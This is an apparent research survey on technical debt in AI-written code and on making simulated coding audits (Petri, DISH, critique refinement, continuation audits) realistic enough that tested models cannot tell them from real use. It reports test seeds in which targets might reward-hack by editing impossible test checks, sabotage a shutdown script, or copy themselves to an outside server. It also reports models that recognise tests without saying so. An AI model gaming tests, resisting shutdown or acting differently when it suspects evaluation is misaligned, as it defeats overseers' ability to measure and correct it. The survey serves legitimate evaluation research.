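*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) followed AI-written code after it entered real projects. The study covered 302,579 commits by five coding assistants (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) in 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. The researchers counted a commit as AI-authored only if its metadata showed this, for example by listing Claude as a co-author.

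For each commit, they ran static analysers on the changed files as they were before and after it. They counted an issue as introduced if it appeared only in the later version, on a line the commit had changed, and as fixed if it appeared only in the earlier version. They then looked for each introduced issue in the latest version of the repository, using the rule it broke and the surrounding code to recognise it even if it had moved.

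A commit by Claude in ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, shows what they found:

```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

The last two lines silently discard any error that occurs while the program reads the file. Catching exceptions too broadly was the most common issue overall, with 41,374 cases, followed by unused variables and parameters. Developers fixed the ArchiveBox example within hours.

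The commits introduced 484,366 issues. Code smells made up 89.3% of them, errors such as undefined variables 6.0%, and security problems 4.7%. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issues, with an average of 17.5 each. The share of commits with issues ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, but people may use the assistants for different kinds of work. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues and found that about 86% were real.

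The assistants also fixed 439,817 smells, about 7,000 more than they introduced, but they added more errors and security problems than they removed. Agents working on real projects evidently do a lot of tidying, mostly of simple, repetitive problems.

Liu and colleagues chose not to use a human baseline because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so an unlabelled commit may not be purely human. Their figures show that AI-authored commits carry debt, but not whether they carry more than other commits. The 89.3% doesn't settle this either, because it describes the kinds of issue the analysers found, and analysers have many more rules for smells than for outright errors.

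Of the trackable issues, 22.7% were still in the latest version. The share was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and those over nine months old (22.8%), so most of the issues that disappear seem to do so early. Some may count as resolved only because someone deleted or rewrote the file.

This isn't comparable to the roughly 80% of smells that stayed in the code in Tufano's study of human projects, because a developer can delete an unused variable in seconds, while those smells take far more work to remove. In Stirling-PDF, a program for editing PDF files, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude added it.

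A study by He and colleagues does have a comparison group, though of projects rather than commits. They compared changes in 807 repositories whose developers had adopted Cursor with changes in other projects over the same period. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, development sped up only temporarily, while analyser warnings and complexity rose and stayed higher. This is better evidence that AI tools add debt, although it can't separate the effect of the model's code from that of developers' hurried work around it.

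### Do agents repeat existing code?

An agent may write a new function when the project already has one that does the same job. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building AI agents. Ordinary clone detectors tend to miss type 4 clones (different code for the same job), so the researchers used a model that turns each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for functions with similar purposes.

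They compared every new function *f* in a pull request with every function *g* that was already in the project, and kept the highest similarity:

score = max cos(*v*(*f*), *v*(*g*))

Here *v* is the embedding, and the cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction. The score excludes functions that someone had only moved or renamed. The average score was 0.287 for agents, nearly twice the 0.153 for people.

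Both averages are surprisingly low, since two functions from the same project usually have something in common. Many pull requests probably scored close to zero, perhaps because they added no functions, which leaves the formula undefined. If the researchers counted these as zero, agents could get a higher average just by adding new functions more often. The result also comes from only one repository, and the researchers checked their filter for moved and renamed functions by hand on just ten cases. The result is a reasonable hint that agents reuse less code, but it can't serve as a target for how much duplication a sandbox should contain.

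*Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from GitClear, a company that analyses code changes. In GitClear's analysis of 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024, copied code became more common than moved or restructured code for the first time. AI assistants arrived during this period, but GitClear's totals mix human and AI-written changes, so other causes are possible.

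Agents may also delete less. In a broader set of 3,858 Python pull requests, Huang and colleagues found that agents and people added almost the same amount of code per changed file (23.8 and 23.0 lines). Agents removed fewer lines than people (16.6 compared with 25.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compares 41 commits by the agent OpenHands with 58 human commits from the same projects. OpenHands deleted fewer lines, with a median of four, and a larger share of its commits added over 100 lines (34% compared with 24%). Both commit samples are tiny, but if agents do add code without deleting it, old code will pile up next to its replacements.

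Reviewers didn't seem to mind the redundancy. Huang and colleagues used a program to classify the emotions in review comments on the larger set of pull requests. Most comments were neutral, whether the code came from humans or agents. Comments on agents' pull requests showed less anger and disgust than comments on humans', but more joy and sadness. The researchers conclude that reviewers overlook the redundancy because the code looks plausible. That goes further than their data, because reviewers may notice a duplicate and still be polite about it, or see no point in getting angry at a machine. The program was also trained on general English, so it may misread technical comments.

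### TODOs about AI code

Al Mujahid and Imran found 81 comments in which developers admit technical debt, among 6,540 that mention an AI tool. Design debt made up 41% of the 81, compared with 72% in Maldonado's data from before such tools. The share of test debt was 21%, up from 2%, and that of requirement debt was 21%, up from 14%. Even with so few comments, the increase in test debt is too large to be due to chance.

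It may still be due to how the researchers chose the comments. Developers who mention Copilot in a TODO often do so because they haven't checked its work, as in "TODO: test this Copilot generated code". The researchers also sorted the comments by AI's role. In 34 of the 81, the developer wasn't sure that the generated code was right, and in another 22 they blamed it for a problem. In 19, AI had helped with existing debt, for example by writing missing tests, and the other six were unclear. One developer kept a function that Copilot had suggested and wrote, "I have no clue what the regex is doing".

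Nearly all of these are people's remarks about AI-written code, so they don't show how often a model writes a TODO of its own. At least one may be an exception, a function with the note "TODO created by Gemini" that only prints "TODO implement me". It looks like a placeholder that the model left for the developer to fill in.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the TODOs that coding agents write themselves, though a rough rate wouldn't be hard to get. Liu and colleagues have already identified more than 300,000 AI-authored commits, and their added lines could be searched for TODO, FIXME, XXX and HACK. The same search on older commits in the same repositories would provide a human baseline, at least for the years before coding assistants. Until someone does this, the claim that models leave out TODO comments is a plausible guess.

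### Whole projects

None of these studies measures the debt in projects that a model wrote from scratch. Ehsani and colleagues reviewed 104 academic and industry sources on debt in AI-assisted development and found no standard benchmark for it, even for smaller pieces of code. They also note that researchers have hardly begun to use tools that detect architectural debt on model-generated systems. This kind of debt concerns how the parts of a project fit together, so researchers can't detect it by looking at single functions.

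Some generated projects are large. Liu and colleagues mention a C compiler in Anthropic's public repositories to which Claude contributed 3,957 commits and nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. They cite it to show how fast such code can appear, and don't report how much debt it has. The compiler also has a long commit history, unlike a sandbox that a model writes in one go.

How the sandbox works determines which existing studies are most relevant. In Petri, the auditor makes up a file when the target opens it, which is a little like writing a single function from a description. The main differences are that the auditor can see what it has already invented and is probably much more capable than GPT-3.5 or CodeLlama. If a builder instead has an agent develop a project over many sessions, the studies of commits are a better guide.

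Judging from these neighbouring cases, a project written in one go would probably have short functions that handle few unusual cases, unused parameters, overly broad exception handlers, and several functions that do nearly the same job. It would probably lack debt that comes from changing earlier code, such as commented-out blocks, half-finished migrations, and clones fixed in only one place. An analyser might report a normal number of smells even though the project had no traces of a long history.

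Researchers could test this guess fairly easily by having a current model write 50 projects from the descriptions of real ones, then running the same analysers and clone detectors on both sets.

### More real code now comes from models

All of these comparisons treat human code as the standard for realistic code, but AI writes a growing share of real code. Liu and colleagues cite 2025 statements by Google and Microsoft that AI wrote over 20% of their new code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. These are the companies' own figures, and all three sell AI coding tools. They may also count differently, since a company could count both lines that a developer accepts from autocomplete and pull requests that an agent writes alone.

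The figures cover new code, and the share of AI-written code in a company's whole codebase changes more slowly. Suppose a project grew by the same amount every year for five years and no code was deleted. If AI wrote none of the new code in the first three years, 20% in the fourth and 80% in the fifth, it wrote 20% of the whole project. An agent that opened a random file would still mostly see code written by people.

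The right standard therefore depends on the age of the project that a sandbox imitates. Repeated helper functions and uniform names may be normal in a service started in 2026, but they would look odd throughout an accounting system from 2012. The baseline counts of TODOs, dead code and clones mostly come from older code, so they suit the accounting system better than the new service. For a new service, a builder would need counts from recent repositories, including those where agents write most of the code.

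## Do tested models notice code that is too clean?

Language models can often tell a simulated coding session from a real one, and in one experiment a model gave "too clean" as a reason. Nobody has shown that the model had noticed a lack of technical debt, because the experiments compare whole sessions, not just the code in them.

Most of these experiments use Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and a measure called the realism win rate.

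### How a Petri audit works

A researcher starts with a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. One seed, from Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, asks for a codebase with a bug in the module that writes HTML tables, and for a failing test. The test also contains a check that no change to the code can satisfy. The audit then goes roughly like this:

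1. The auditor reads the seed and writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. It also defines the target's tools, such as one for reading files.
2. The auditor writes the first message as the user. Here it asks the target to fix the failing test by changing only the code, not the tests.
3. The target calls a tool, for example to open the file with the bug. The auditor makes up the result and sends it back.
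4. The two models carry on for a limited number of turns. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another, so one audit may have several branches.
5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores what the target did.

In step 3, the target sees only the code it asks for and the file names in any directory listing. If it opens three files, a TODO in a fourth can't make the session look more real. The auditor also has to stay consistent with everything it has already invented. If it changes a function's name between tool calls, the target may notice that too.

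### How researchers compute the realism win rate

The judge receives two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use. The prompt tells it that one of them is a test and asks it to rank them by realism. The researchers repeat this with *N* real transcripts and calculate

win rate = (pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic) / *N*

If the judge compares an audit with 25 real sessions and picks the audit as the real one 8 times, the audit's win rate is 32%. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50% on average. The judge's accuracy is 100% minus the win rate, so a 5% win rate means the judge identified the audit in 95% of pairs.

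Kissane and colleagues also tried having the judge rate single transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently gave real coding sessions low scores, and its ratings clustered around a few values. Comparing pairs avoids some of these problems, because even a judge that would rate every transcript as a test has to pick one from each pair.

But the win rate depends on which real transcripts the researchers use. If those are all short, a judge can pick out the audit by its length rather than by anything unrealistic in it. Kissane and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked a judge to find one audit among many real chats, and they dropped that version of the test. The judge also has an advantage over the target because it is told one of the two transcripts is a test and can compare them.

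### Real prompts, tools and codebases

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a directory of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, with an index and tools for browsing and copying them. They tested this on five seeds about reward hacking, or satisfying a test without doing the job it was meant to check. Each seed was like the HTML one, but with a bug in a different kind of software: a table writer, a database library, a plotting library, a testing framework and a machine-learning library. A target was reward hacking if it edited the impossible check even though the user had told it to leave the tests alone.

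Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge in ten audits per seed. The judge compared each audit with 25 sessions from Kissane's use of Claude Code. With the real material, the average win rate over 1,250 comparisons (50 audits times 25 sessions) rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge still picked out the audit about two thirds of the time.

Giving the auditor real system prompts and tool definitions but no codebases also raised the win rate substantially, compared with both plain Petri and Petri with a realism filter. The filter is a separate model that sends unrealistic actions back to the auditor for rewriting. So part of the improvement didn't come from real code, and the 32.8% is the result of all three resources together.

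Even the part that did come from real code can't be attributed to technical debt, because a real codebase also has a believable directory structure, a real bug and files that fit together. For the plotting seed, the auditor could use an actual bug from Matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When the researchers supplied codebases less relevant to the seeds, the audits became slightly less realistic, and the auditor more often ignored the real code and wrote its own.

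The resources also helped with three ordinary tasks, such as fixing a failing test with no trap in it, though the researchers ran only three audits per task for each method.

Greater realism did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked the tests. The rate rose slightly for the older Sonnet 3.7, but the error bars were wide. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behaviour only when they are at least 99% sure whether they are in a test. A win rate of 32.8% is far from that kind of uncertainty for the judge, so the experiment can't rule out that a more realistic audit would have changed the result.

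### What the judge called "too clean"

In an appendix, Kissane and colleagues examined how the judge justified its choices. They used a single seed, separate from the five, that set an open-ended debugging task meant to reveal whether the target cheats. After skimming the judge's reasoning, they chose four features that the judge seemed to rely on: a transcript that was too clean, unrealistic user behaviour, artificial pressure and inconsistent tool results. A second judge then counted how often the first cited each feature when it correctly identified the audit.

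| Feature cited by the judge | With real resources |
|---|---|
| Transcript too clean | Substantially less often |
| Unrealistic user behaviour | Less often |
| Artificial pressure | Less often |
| Inconsistent tool results | Slightly more often |

The researchers think tool results became less consistent because a project based on real material is more complicated and harder for the auditor to keep track of. A sandbox builder who adds technical debt could run into the same problem if a model has to keep track of all of it.

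This is the most direct evidence that models can recognize a test by its tidiness, but it is weak evidence about technical debt. "Too clean" describes the transcript as a whole, so it could refer to code without TODO comments, commands that always succeed, a user who never makes a typo, or a project with only four files. The real resources changed the prompts, tools and code at once, and nobody varied the debt alone, so they could have fixed any of these problems.

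The count also leaves out the cases in which the judge was wrong. A judge might call real sessions "too clean" nearly as often as simulated ones, which would make the label a poor way to recognise a test, even if it is common. To find out, the researchers would need to count how often the judge applies it to real transcripts.

The reasons a model gives for its answer may not be the ones that determined it. Kissane and colleagues raise this problem when explaining why they don't rely on what the target says about being tested. It applies equally to a judge that says a transcript is too clean.

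### When the task itself looks like a test

Some tasks are so unusual that the code hardly matters. In another seed, the target works through small programming jobs until it gets an alert that a new model is about to replace it. The target could sabotage the script that will shut it down, because the script is writable. Kissane and colleagues compared these audits with a mix of ordinary Claude Code sessions and chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The chats involved either harmful requests or users in unusual or vulnerable situations.

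| Version of the shutdown audit | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original seed with real resources | Near 0% |
| Rewritten seed | 15.0% |
| Rewritten seed with real resources | 19.3% |

In the rewritten version, the target first makes progress on a long machine-learning project, and the alert appears at the end of an ordinary tool result. The rewrite helped much more than real resources did, so adding convincing TODO comments to the original scenario would probably have helped very little.

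For the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Souly and colleagues built a version of Petri that closely imitates Claude Code. In 74% of comparisons, Sonnet 4.5 judged its transcripts less test-like than the original Petri's. But when the task gave the target a chance to sabotage safety research, every model they tested this way still found the simulation more test-like than real use. In 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 also suggested, unprompted, that it might be in a test. The figures for a preview version of Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%.

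Models also mistake real conversations for tests. When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to choose the harmful WildChat conversations as the tests and the Claude Code sessions as real. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real harmful conversations, and the models mentioned a possible test in about 1% of their responses. A suspicious remark during an audit therefore doesn't prove that the model found a flaw in the simulation.

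### Coding audits of newer models

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two ways of making audits more realistic. The first, DISH, runs the target inside a real agent harness, the software that gives a coding agent its instructions and tools. They used Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for OpenAI's and Gemini CLI for Google's. DISH intercepts the traffic between the harness and the target, so the auditor can control what the target sees. The prompts and tool definitions are real, but the auditor invents the files.

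The researchers used 12 coding seeds and a reworded version of each. Most scenarios were high-stakes, such as one where the target could copy itself to an outside server. A copy of the target served as the judge.

| Target and judge | Plain Petri | With DISH |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

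Only the improvements for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Every model except Sonnet 4.6 still recognised at least about 97% of the DISH audits. The researchers also tested the real resources from Kissane and colleagues on these seeds, and with GPT-5.5 the win rate was at most 1%. That is far below the 32.8% in the original experiment, but the scenarios, judge and real transcripts were different.

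The second method, critique refinement, uses a copy of the target to critique the auditor's drafts. Before the auditor sends a message or a tool result, the copy explains what would make it look more like real use, and the auditor rewrites it. The copy then picks the more realistic of the two versions for the next round. The researchers can increase the number of rounds or refine several drafts in parallel.

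Four parallel drafts with two rounds each raised the win rate on Petri's general seeds, most of which aren't about coding, from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The researchers estimate that an efficient version would cost about $19 per audit for Sonnet 4.6, compared with $0.93 for plain Petri.

In the coding audits, combining DISH with critique refinement worked best for every model. Even with this combination, the judge was right in 91% of pairs for GPT-5.5.

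Adding critique refinement to DISH also made the targets say much less about being tested. Opus 4.7's average score for such remarks fell from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A target may still recognise a test without mentioning it, so a builder who only searches transcripts for suspicious remarks could badly overestimate how realistic the sandbox is.

Small differences in these win rates mean little, because the results changed depending on whether the system prompt came before or after the conversation in the transcript, especially for Opus 4.7. DISH kept its advantage over plain Petri in both arrangements. For most models, it also kept that advantage when the researchers removed the system prompts, tool definitions and automatic reminders before showing the transcripts to the judge. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose win rate fell back to roughly the level of plain Petri.

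### The same tasks in real and simulated surroundings

High-stakes seeds can't show how much the code matters, because a judge may recognise the scenario, so the best comparisons use ordinary tasks from real work. When Souly and colleagues reran their institute's own Claude Code tasks in simulation, most of the models did worse than chance at telling the simulated sessions from the real ones. The most accurate model, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right 62% of the time (a win rate of 38%).

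This result counts against the idea that models easily spot invented code. Sonnet 4.5 made up the tool results in these simulations, including any file contents, with no real codebase to copy from. If that code was unusually tidy, the models either didn't notice or didn't treat it as a sign of a test. However, the institute's real projects may have been fairly tidy too, or Claude Code may have written much of their code. Souly and colleagues did not compare the amount of technical debt in the simulated and real code.

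More recent models did better in a similar experiment. Ahlqvist and colleagues took 50 real Claude Code sessions from fellows at a research programme and gave Petri the first user message from each, and its auditor tried to recreate the rest. The judge, again a copy of the target, then compared every recreation with all 50 real sessions, so each figure below is based on 2,500 pairs.

| Target and judge | Plain Petri | With critique refinement | With DISH |
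|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 46.9% | 51.4% | 44.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 33.1% | 25.9% |
| Opus 4.7 | 21.8% | 32.9% | 22.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 14.1% | 27.1% | 29.0% |

Haiku 4.5 could barely distinguish the recreations from real work, while Opus 4.8 identified 86% of those from plain Petri. Both the target and the judge differ between these results, but the judge probably explains most of the difference. When Kissane and colleagues kept the same judge and replaced the target with another company's model, the win rate hardly changed, whereas different judges gave very different results. A sandbox that seems realistic to one model may therefore not seem realistic to another.

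The recreations did worse when the judge compared each one only with the original session for the same task. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the better of the two methods stayed below 20%. Seeing two versions of the same task probably makes it easier to tell which one is the recreation.

In this comparison, the researchers cut every transcript off before the second user message, so the judge couldn't rely on the simulated user's later behavior. With DISH, the system prompt and tools also came from the real harness. Most of the remaining clues must therefore be in the tool results or in the agent's responses to them. Tool results include the code, so missing technical debt would show up there.

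They also include many other clues. For example, an invented test run might finish too quickly, an error message might refer to a line that doesn't exist, or a package might have a version number that nobody ever released. Ahlqvist and colleagues did not sort the clues by type. They analysed the critiques that copies of the target wrote during critique refinement, but their aim was to find out why some audits drifted from their purpose. Those critiques would be a good place to look for complaints about tidy code, because the copy commented on each tool result before the target saw it.

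For Opus 4.7, the researchers repeated the experiment with different auditors and reworded tasks, and the results conflicted. On average, the judge preferred DISH to plain Petri in 59.2% of direct comparisons, yet plain Petri did slightly better against the original sessions (15.8%, compared with 13.6% for DISH). The researchers suggest that transcripts can be realistic in different ways, so a single number doesn't always rank them consistently. A sandbox with more believable code could in principle beat the old version and still do no better against real work.

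### Starting from real sessions

An auditor has less to invent if the session is already under way. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* used 100 sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of real coding-agent sessions. A model chose where to cut off each session, and an auditor continued from there for up to three exchanges. The tested models were Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

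The researchers checked realism on 90 of the 900 audits, comparing them with 30 other real sessions.

| Transcript | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original real sessions | 43% |
| Continuations of those sessions | 42% |
| Petri audits built from scratch | 29% |

The real sessions scored 43%, so 50% is not always the right target. The gap of about one percentage point between originals and continuations could easily be due to chance. Length doesn't explain the result, which was almost the same when the researchers cut each pair to equal length (45% and 44%).

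However, much of what the judge read was real, because it included the session up to the cut. The target also saw that part of the session, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't test whether the auditor can write believable code. The 90 audits came from only ten original sessions, and differences between those sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in win rate. DeepSeek V4 Flash was both the judge and the auditor, and it may be less likely than a stronger judge to notice its own habits.

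The audits built from scratch are more useful for studying tidiness. Their auditor had the same basic prompt as the auditor that continued real sessions. The prompt includes a warning that a codebase with four files is "obviously artificial" and a request for "realistic clutter" in directories, search results and logs. The win rate was still only 29%, so this request didn't make up for the lack of a real session. But this kind of clutter is mostly extra files and output. The prompt doesn't include a request for dead code, copied functions or half-finished migrations, so the result doesn't show what effect those would have had.

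The original code also doesn't represent old software maintained by people, because the researchers chose only sessions in which the agent had written all of the code. Any debt in those sessions was therefore probably closer to what models leave behind than to the debt in a ten-year-old accounting system.

The targets rarely voiced suspicion. A scanner found signs that the target might suspect a test in 5 of the 900 audits, compared with 1 of the 100 original sessions. Two of the five remarks came from Kimi K3, and neither was about tidy code. One raised the possibility that a locked file was part of a test mechanism. The other said that an identifier from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, looked like a "fake mocked value". The auditor had to invent that identifier because it had no access to the actual repository.

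Other researchers also start with real work. LURE, a method by Ivanov and Africa, replays a real agent session and adds one test request at the end. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, its realism approaches that of real conversations. They also describe an OpenAI method in which a new model responds to anonymised real conversations and shows signs of suspecting a test about as often as it does in normal traffic.

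A company can go further and test a model on its own developers' projects. Anthropic started some of its audits of Claude Mythos 5 from selected internal Claude Code sessions, which would contain whatever debt the company's code had. Outside researchers can't repeat this without access to the private data. These audits also can't show whether the debt itself makes the test more convincing, because everything else in the session before the audit starts is real too.

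## How can debt be added so that it is believable?

Sandbox builders can keep the technical debt that real code already has, let coding agents produce it over many rounds of changes, add it to clean code by editing, or write comments that admit it. Most published tools had another purpose, such as training smell detectors or making coding benchmarks harder. Their makers mainly checked that the code still ran and had the intended smell, which isn't enough to make the code's history believable.

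| Method | Input | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | A real repository and its history | Reviewing the project for secrets and personal data | The clean-up removes the debt or leaves references that lead nowhere |
| Grow it | A series of changing specifications | One agent session per change | Too much duplication, and tests that already fail |
| Edit it in | A clean project with tests | About 2 million tokens per change in the agent-based tool below | Smells that resemble one another and have no history |
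| Write comments | Existing code and counts from real projects | Checking each comment against the code | Comments that don't match the project |

### Keeping the debt of real code

Debt in real code already has real causes, so a builder mainly has to avoid removing it. Preparing the code can easily do that, because many traces of debt look like noise. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito et al., 2026) describes a planned comparison of fixes by agents and developers. To identify which parts of the code each fix touches, the study will ignore differences in formatting, comments, variable names, file paths, and the order of declarations and imports. That suits the comparison, but these details also show a project's age.

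The table below is inferred from what each preparation step does to the files, not from an experiment.

| Step | What it destroys | Gentler version |
|---|---|---|
| Run a formatter on every file | Mixed spacing, quotation marks and line breaks | Leave the files as they are |
| Delete unused code automatically | Dead functions and unused imports | Delete only what stops the project from building |
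| Strip all comments | TODOs, commented-out code and the reasons for workarounds | Replace only the secrets and names inside comments |
| Blank out names and ticket numbers | The link between a comment and its author or ticket | Use the same invented substitute everywhere |
| Reduce the history to one commit | The age and author of every line | Keep the commits, and move all dates by the same amount |

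A formatter removes the least debt, since it leaves names, clones and dead functions alone. Asking a language model to tidy the project removes far more. The cleaning tool that Xue and colleagues built removed 91.6% of the smells from their 450,000 Python functions. If it removed commented-out code at that average rate, fewer than 900 of the original 10,509 blocks would be left. In a separate test on 50 repositories, only 91.3% of the code the tool cleaned still worked correctly.

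Private code needs some scrubbing, and a builder can do it without losing the debt:

1. Search the code, settings, comments and commit messages for people, customers, internal addresses, ticket numbers and passwords.
2. Make a list that gives each one an invented substitute of the same form.
3. Apply the list to the whole project at once, including its history.
4. Build the project and run its tests.
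5. Have a person read the remaining comments, because a search will miss a customer whom somebody mentioned only by nickname.

The invented comment below shows the difference between blanking out and substituting:

```python
# Original
# TODO(mkeller): drop after PAY-1182, Nordbank still sends the old format

# Blanked out
# TODO(REDACTED): drop after REDACTED, REDACTED still sends the old format

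# Substituted
# TODO(jlind): drop after BIL-1182, Estbank still sends the old format
```

The blanked-out version makes it obvious that somebody prepared the file. The substituted one is believable as long as `jlind` also has commits and other tickets start with `BIL`.

Public code needs less scrubbing, but a model may recognise a well-known project from its training data. Recent public code may also be partly written by AI, so Coppola and colleagues will use only commits from before 2021. A builder who wants a project written by people could apply the same cut-off.

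### Growing debt through repeated changes

Much debt builds up because requirements change after developers write the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) reproduces this process with 36 problems in which an agent writes a program and then extends it several times. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code that at first has to handle only Python. Later specifications add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that built Python into the core of the first version must either rewrite that core or work around it.

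A sandbox builder could adapt the procedure like this:

1. Write a series of specifications that describe only what the program should do, and make sure that some later ones upset earlier assumptions.
2. Give the first one to an agent in an empty directory.
3. Start a new session for each later specification. The agent gets the existing code but not the earlier conversation, much like a developer who takes over a project.
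4. After each session, run the tests for every specification so far and repair any failures.
5. Save the result as commits with plausible authors and dates.

(The last two steps are additions for sandboxes. Orlanski and colleagues keep their tests hidden and let failures accumulate, because they want to measure them.)

A reader can follow how the resulting debt built up. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. It started with a standard call for reading command-line options and later had a hand-written loop that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. The agent never moved the repeated logic into a helper function.

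The trouble is that agents produce too much of this debt. Orlanski and colleagues measure verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. They also measure erosion, which shows how far a program's complexity is concentrated in a few functions. Each function *f* has a mass

mass(*f*) = complexity(*f*) × √lines(*f*)

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 36 lines with a complexity of 12, and six functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 72 and the small ones have 12 each, so erosion is 72/144, or 50%.

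| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 473 open-source Python repositories | 34% | 19% |
| Agents' programs, average | 68% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5, with a list of wasteful habits to avoid | 21% | 21% |

Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. A project grown with a plain prompt could therefore look artificial because it has too much debt. The list of habits to avoid brought GPT-5.5 close to the repositories on verbosity but well below them on erosion. A builder could try using each prompt for some of the sessions, though nobody has tested that mixture. The list also lowered the share of stages at which GPT-5.5's program passed every test, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

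Neither measure covers TODO comments or half-finished migrations. A builder could create a half-finished migration by stopping a session partway through one and giving the next agent an unrelated task.

Broken tests are the most serious failure. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three changes from real Python projects. Agents made each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier work and once on top of the agents' own. In two thirds of the cases where agents built on their own work, the code they started from already failed earlier tests. Only 1.9% of the changes made to such code ended with all tests passing. When the inherited code did pass the earlier tests, agents did not do measurably worse than they did with the developers' code. Without the repairs in step 4,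 a builder will probably produce broken software, and the agent under test may spend the session fixing it.

In *SlopCodeBench*, the average stage cost $1.51 with GPT-5.5 and $3.17 with Opus 4.6, so eight stages would cost about $12 and $25 respectively. A large service would cost much more, partly because each stage tends to cost more than the one before. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) also reports that agents do more rework as debt accumulates over a long series of changes.

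Debt that arises by accident may be more believable than debt an agent adds on purpose, though the evidence for this comes from bugs. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked an agent either to introduce a bug or to add a feature without breaking anything, and kept the feature attempts that broke a test anyway. The accidental bugs had a similar mix of types to bugs in human edits, while most of the deliberate ones fell into two categories. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) likewise found that people preferred bugs that arose when a model rewrote existing code to bugs made by deliberate modification.

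However, the changes that contained the accidental bugs were very large, averaging 4.2 files and about 416 added lines, compared with 2.6 files and 36 lines in a set of human edits. Builders who use this method should therefore ask for small features.

### Editing debt into clean code

A refactoring done backwards adds a smell to code that still works. Zhang and Kishi (2026), in *SACS*, do this in Java with fixed rules:

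- To make a method too long, they find another method that it calls and copy that method's statements into it.
- To make a class too large, they merge it with its parent class or with a class that it uses as a field.
- To create "feature envy" (a method that relies mainly on another class's data), they move the method to a related class.

Zhang and Kishi automatically accepted merged methods with more than 30 lines. Three experienced Java developers judged the shorter ones, but didn't check one another's decisions. An earlier technique by Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) had no human review. The technique supplied data for ten Java applications, according to *How to Improve Deep Learning for Software Analytics* (2022), but Zhang and Kishi point out that the altered code didn't always contain a code smell. False positives are a common problem in this field, according to *A systematic literature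 review on the code smells datasets and validation mechanisms* (2023), which examined 45 articles that present new data sets.

These checks establish whether a piece of code has a smell, but not how many smells a realistic project would have. Half of the examples in Zhang and Kishi's training set are smelly, because that proportion suits a program that learns to detect smells. When they had developers check every class and method in six real projects, 5.7% of the methods were too long and 7.4% of the classes were too large. These rates are a better guide for a sandbox than the proportion in the training set.

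An agent can add kinds of debt that would be hard to write as rules. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmellBench*, used one to add seven kinds of smell, including dead code, to popular Python projects such as pandas:

1. They select files with more than 500 lines.
2. The agent proposes five places where the smell would be easy to add, with at most two in the same file. Without guidance, agents tend to favour the files they open first.
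3. The agent edits the code to add the smell.
4. The researchers run tests that cover the changed methods and send any failures back to the agent. If the tests fail again, they discard the case.

This produced 294 cases, each with about 230 changed lines in four files. A case used about 2 million tokens on average, but most were cached and therefore much cheaper.

The code still passes its tests, but this is weaker evidence that it works than it sounds, because the repair prompt lets the agent change the tests too. Lin and colleagues did not check whether the smells looked realistic, and they admit that the smells resemble one another. For the harder cases of feature envy, they also told the agent to disguise the smell and add a red herring. That makes sense for a difficult exam, but it is less realistic because developers rarely hide debt on purpose.

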